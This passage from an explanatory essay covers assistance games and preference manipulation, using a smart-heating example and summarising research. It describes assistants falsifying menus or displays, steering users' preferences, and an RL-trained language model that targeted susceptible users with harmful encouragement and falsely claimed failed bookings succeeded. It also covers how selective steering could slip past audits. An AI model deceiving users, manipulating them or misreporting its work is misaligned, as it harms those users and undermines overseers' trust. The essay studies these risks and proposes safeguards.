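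In one example, a person has to choose between two machines on a shared computer cluster. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the processor. Both machines are the ordinary kind, so a choice from an accurate menu would reveal only which brand the person prefers. The assistant alters the menu so that one machine appears to be built for graphics processors. The person's choice now reveals which kind of machine they prefer, and the assistant uses this to schedule their later jobs.

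A heating system could get better evidence from a similar trick, because some people may override a new setting as soon as they see it on the display. If the display still shows 21.5 °C during a probe at 20 °C, any override is a response to the cold. But the system would be deceiving the occupant about their own home.

The incentive arises when the person knows something the assistant needs, chooses whatever is best for them at that moment, and has no other way to pass it on. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every best pair of strategies has either the assistant interfering or the person picking options to send a signal. The person could choose the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics processors", whatever they thought of that machine. Few people would do this without first agreeing on a code.

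If the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, the assistant no longer needs to interfere. In at least one best pair of strategies, the person then takes what they see at face value and chooses naturally, and the assistant hides nothing. For example, the heating system can ask "Were you cold today?" instead of showing a false display. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the person has the missing information.

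The theorem assumes that both sides understand each other's messages and that communicating takes no time or effort, though Emmons and colleagues accept that real communication does. In the earlier example, interrupting the occupant with a question counted as a loss of 0.5 units. If the designer counts that loss but assigns none to a false display, the system will choose lying over asking. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the best solutions is honest, and dishonest ones may do equally well. A designer should therefore forbid false readings outright.

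Withholding information can sometimes be harmless or even useful. Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference from deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. An occupant who has agreed to a blank display on some days knows what information is missing. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A short summary shows which is better, and a full manual also shows by how much. If people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, they get slightly more on average with the summary (3.93 against 3.86 in the version they describe). But the assistant could show the summary first and link to the manual, so even in this case it has little reason to hide the manual.

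### Changing what the person wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that a person's reward function stays the same. In their model, the system's action $a_t$ affects both the next state of the world and the person's next reward function:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In one thought experiment, a man called Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories, but would enjoy them once he believed them. He rates the first such recommendation −100 and each later one 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob would never want this before he was converted, but always would afterwards.

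Heating can work the same way. Suppose an occupant likes 23 °C but would come to prefer 20 °C after 30 days at that temperature, and suppose each degree of heating saved offsets one unit of discomfort a day. At first, holding the room at 20 °C causes 9 units of discomfort a day and saves 3, a net loss of 6. After 30 days the occupant is comfortable and the system gains 3 a day, so it breaks even after another 60 days. If discomfort is measured against the occupant's original preference instead, the system loses 6 a day for as long as they live there.

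A shorter planning horizon would prevent this, but not every kind of influence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and damages trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it, while a more far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe in general. They then compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
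|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Favours making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock them in, or make the person miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still influence them |
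| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has decided are correct | Somebody has to decide |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

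The last objective is one of two that Carroll and colleagues devised themselves. It requires the system to do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other improves on for some of those reward functions without being worse for others. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

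Each objective either allows influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious to do much. Carroll and colleagues think designers can't avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, though they point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would.

The dilemma is probably milder for a thermostat than for a therapy chatbot. Therapy is supposed to change people, so ruling out influence would defeat its purpose. The obvious form of inaction for a heating system is to hold the temperature the occupant last chose, and the occupant loses little if the system never changes their tastes.

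Recent theory allows a person's preferences to change, but not in response to what the assistant does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. This guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of preferences, $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(T)}$, is fixed before play begins. An occupant may therefore like 23 °C in January and 20 °C in March, but January's heating can't have caused the change. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when later preferences may depend on earlier rounds, which is when steering is possible.

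### Language models that target susceptible users

Bob is hypothetical, but training can produce similar behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Some talked to a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, and others wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, help with a booking, or answers to political questions.

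Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement. When the booking tool failed, the model claimed to have made the booking, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings if it admitted the failure.

The researchers then divided the therapy users into those who would reward harmful encouragement and those who wouldn't. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. This still happened when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible.

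The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

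The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The researchers designed the ratings so that harmful behaviour would earn high ratings, and they admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. They did find similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and coauthors, with real people and lower stakes, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people rating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well those tactics work. This separation is useful because a model that rarely uses such tactics may use them mainly when they work.

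A heating company could make the same mistake by training one controller on the overrides from thousands of homes. The controller might learn which occupants never complain. Suppose it manages 10,000 flats and keeps 200 of them at 20 °C when their occupants like 23 °C, while everyone else is comfortable. Average discomfort across all the flats is then 0.18 units a day, but in those 200 it is 9. The company should therefore look separately at people who never use the dial.

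### When there is no settled preference to find

People can't report preferences they haven't formed, and *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that unformed preferences are common. A new hiker who has never heard that the depth of a boot's tread matters can't say how deep it should be. Asking is enough for some features, such as price, but for others people need to see examples or hear an explanation before they can form a view.

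Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

The researchers also built CoShop, a test in which language models help simulated shoppers whose preferences develop in this way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a complete list of preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When shoppers still had to learn what mattered, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation with the model. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas.

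This is good evidence that asking questions isn't always enough, but CoShop can't show whether an assistant steered anyone. Each simulated shopper starts with a target item that the assistant can't change, and explanations only uncover features of that item. In the human study, a preference counted as formed if the participant wrote one down, so the researchers didn't learn whether different examples would have produced a different answer.

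Checking whether the order in which people try the options affects their answers would help to distinguish helping them form a preference from steering them. Suppose the occupant has no view on how warm the bedroom should be at night. The system could explain the effects on comfort and on the heating bill, then let them try 20 and 21 °C in the evening. If people tend to reach the same view whichever temperature they try first, the system is probably helping them to form a preference. If their answer depends on the order, and the system picks the order that saves more energy, it is steering them.

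An occupant can try only one temperature first, so a company would have to randomise the order across many homes and compare the results. Even then, the comparison wouldn't catch an explanation that misleads everyone equally. Someone with no stake in the answer should therefore write the explanation, and the occupant should be able to reconsider after living with their choice.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

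One remedy is to judge every outcome by what the person wanted before the system acted. The system would then gain nothing from the 30 cold days that shift a person's preference from 23 °C to 20 °C. But it would also hold people to their old preferences when they had good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it. This remedy also doesn't prevent the locked panel, because the system still has to estimate what the occupant originally wanted and can bias that estimate.

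Armstrong and colleagues propose separating what the system learns from how it acts. They compare the idea to following an instruction in an envelope. If the system must do whatever the envelope says in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. If it must do what the note would have said had nobody switched it on, forging the note achieves nothing. Formally, they choose a default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right reward function by what the learning process would have concluded under that policy:

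$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For the heating system, the default policy could be to keep the room cool for two days with the panel working. Locking the real panel wouldn't change what the occupant would have done on those days. Learning from what a person would have done under a default policy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In a simulation where the mother was certain to say "banker", an agent with this rule went straight to the money and earned 9.9. An ordinary agent earned 9.5 because it first went to ask her, though it could already predict her answer.

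Choosing the default policy is difficult because the choice determines what counts as the truth. In the simulation, the default was to ask the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. The system must also predict what the occupant would have done, which brings back all the problems with response models. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance and give up some of their ability to correct mistakes later.

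A version that is easier to build uses two programs. The first runs the probes and updates the belief. It has no access to the energy score, and it gets a record of whether the dial was working directly from the panel's hardware. The second uses that belief to set the temperature. This removes the simplest reason to lock the panel, but what the second program does between probes still affects the evidence. If it keeps the room cool for a week before a probe, the occupant may already be wearing a jumper when the probe begins.

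*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. It sets a budget for the whole period and a cap on the shift in any one step. If the measure is the occupant's ideal temperature, a half-degree shift that lasts 30 days uses 15 degree-days of the budget. This directly targets slow changes in what people want, but nobody can observe what the occupant would have come to like without the system. A company could estimate the average shift by comparing homes with and without adaptive heating, but not the shift in this occupant. A fixed limit also treats all changes alike, whether someone has discovered that they enjoy a cooler room or has just given up complaining.

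Finally, an outside auditor can check whether the system's probability estimates shift in a predictable direction after probes. If the system starts from even odds and probes without steering the answer, the probability it assigns to the warm type should not change on average. Over 100 flats, the average change should usually be within 0.07 of zero. If the system locked every panel, the average change would be −0.32, which is easy to detect.

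Selective steering is much harder to detect. If the system locked one panel in ten, the average drift would be about −0.03, and the auditor would need roughly 500 flats for that drift to reach two standard errors, a common threshold. Even then, the auditor would miss it about half the time. If the system targeted 2% of occupants, the auditor would need more than 12,000 flats.

Drift doesn't prove that anyone is steering, either. If the warm type overrides on 30% of cool days, rather than the 80% the response model assumes, an honest system's average belief will fall from 0.50 to 0.32. And the faulty panel that records overrides at random would pass the audit, since it causes no drift.

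A better audit compares the system's probabilities with people's answers. Among the flats where the system puts the probability of the warm type at 0.18, about 18% of occupants should like a warm room. Someone other than the system can ask a random sample of them whether they do. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 25% will say they like warmth if the system was honest, and about 50% if it had locked or scrambled the panels. A sample of 50 would usually be enough, but the auditor should separately sample people who never touch the dial, in case the system has targeted them.

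Even this audit can't detect a changed preference, because an occupant who has come to like 20 °C will confirm that they do. The operator therefore needs a record of what each person said they liked before the system started. If someone now prefers a temperature that uses less energy, the auditor should show them both answers and ask whether they are happy with how the change came about.
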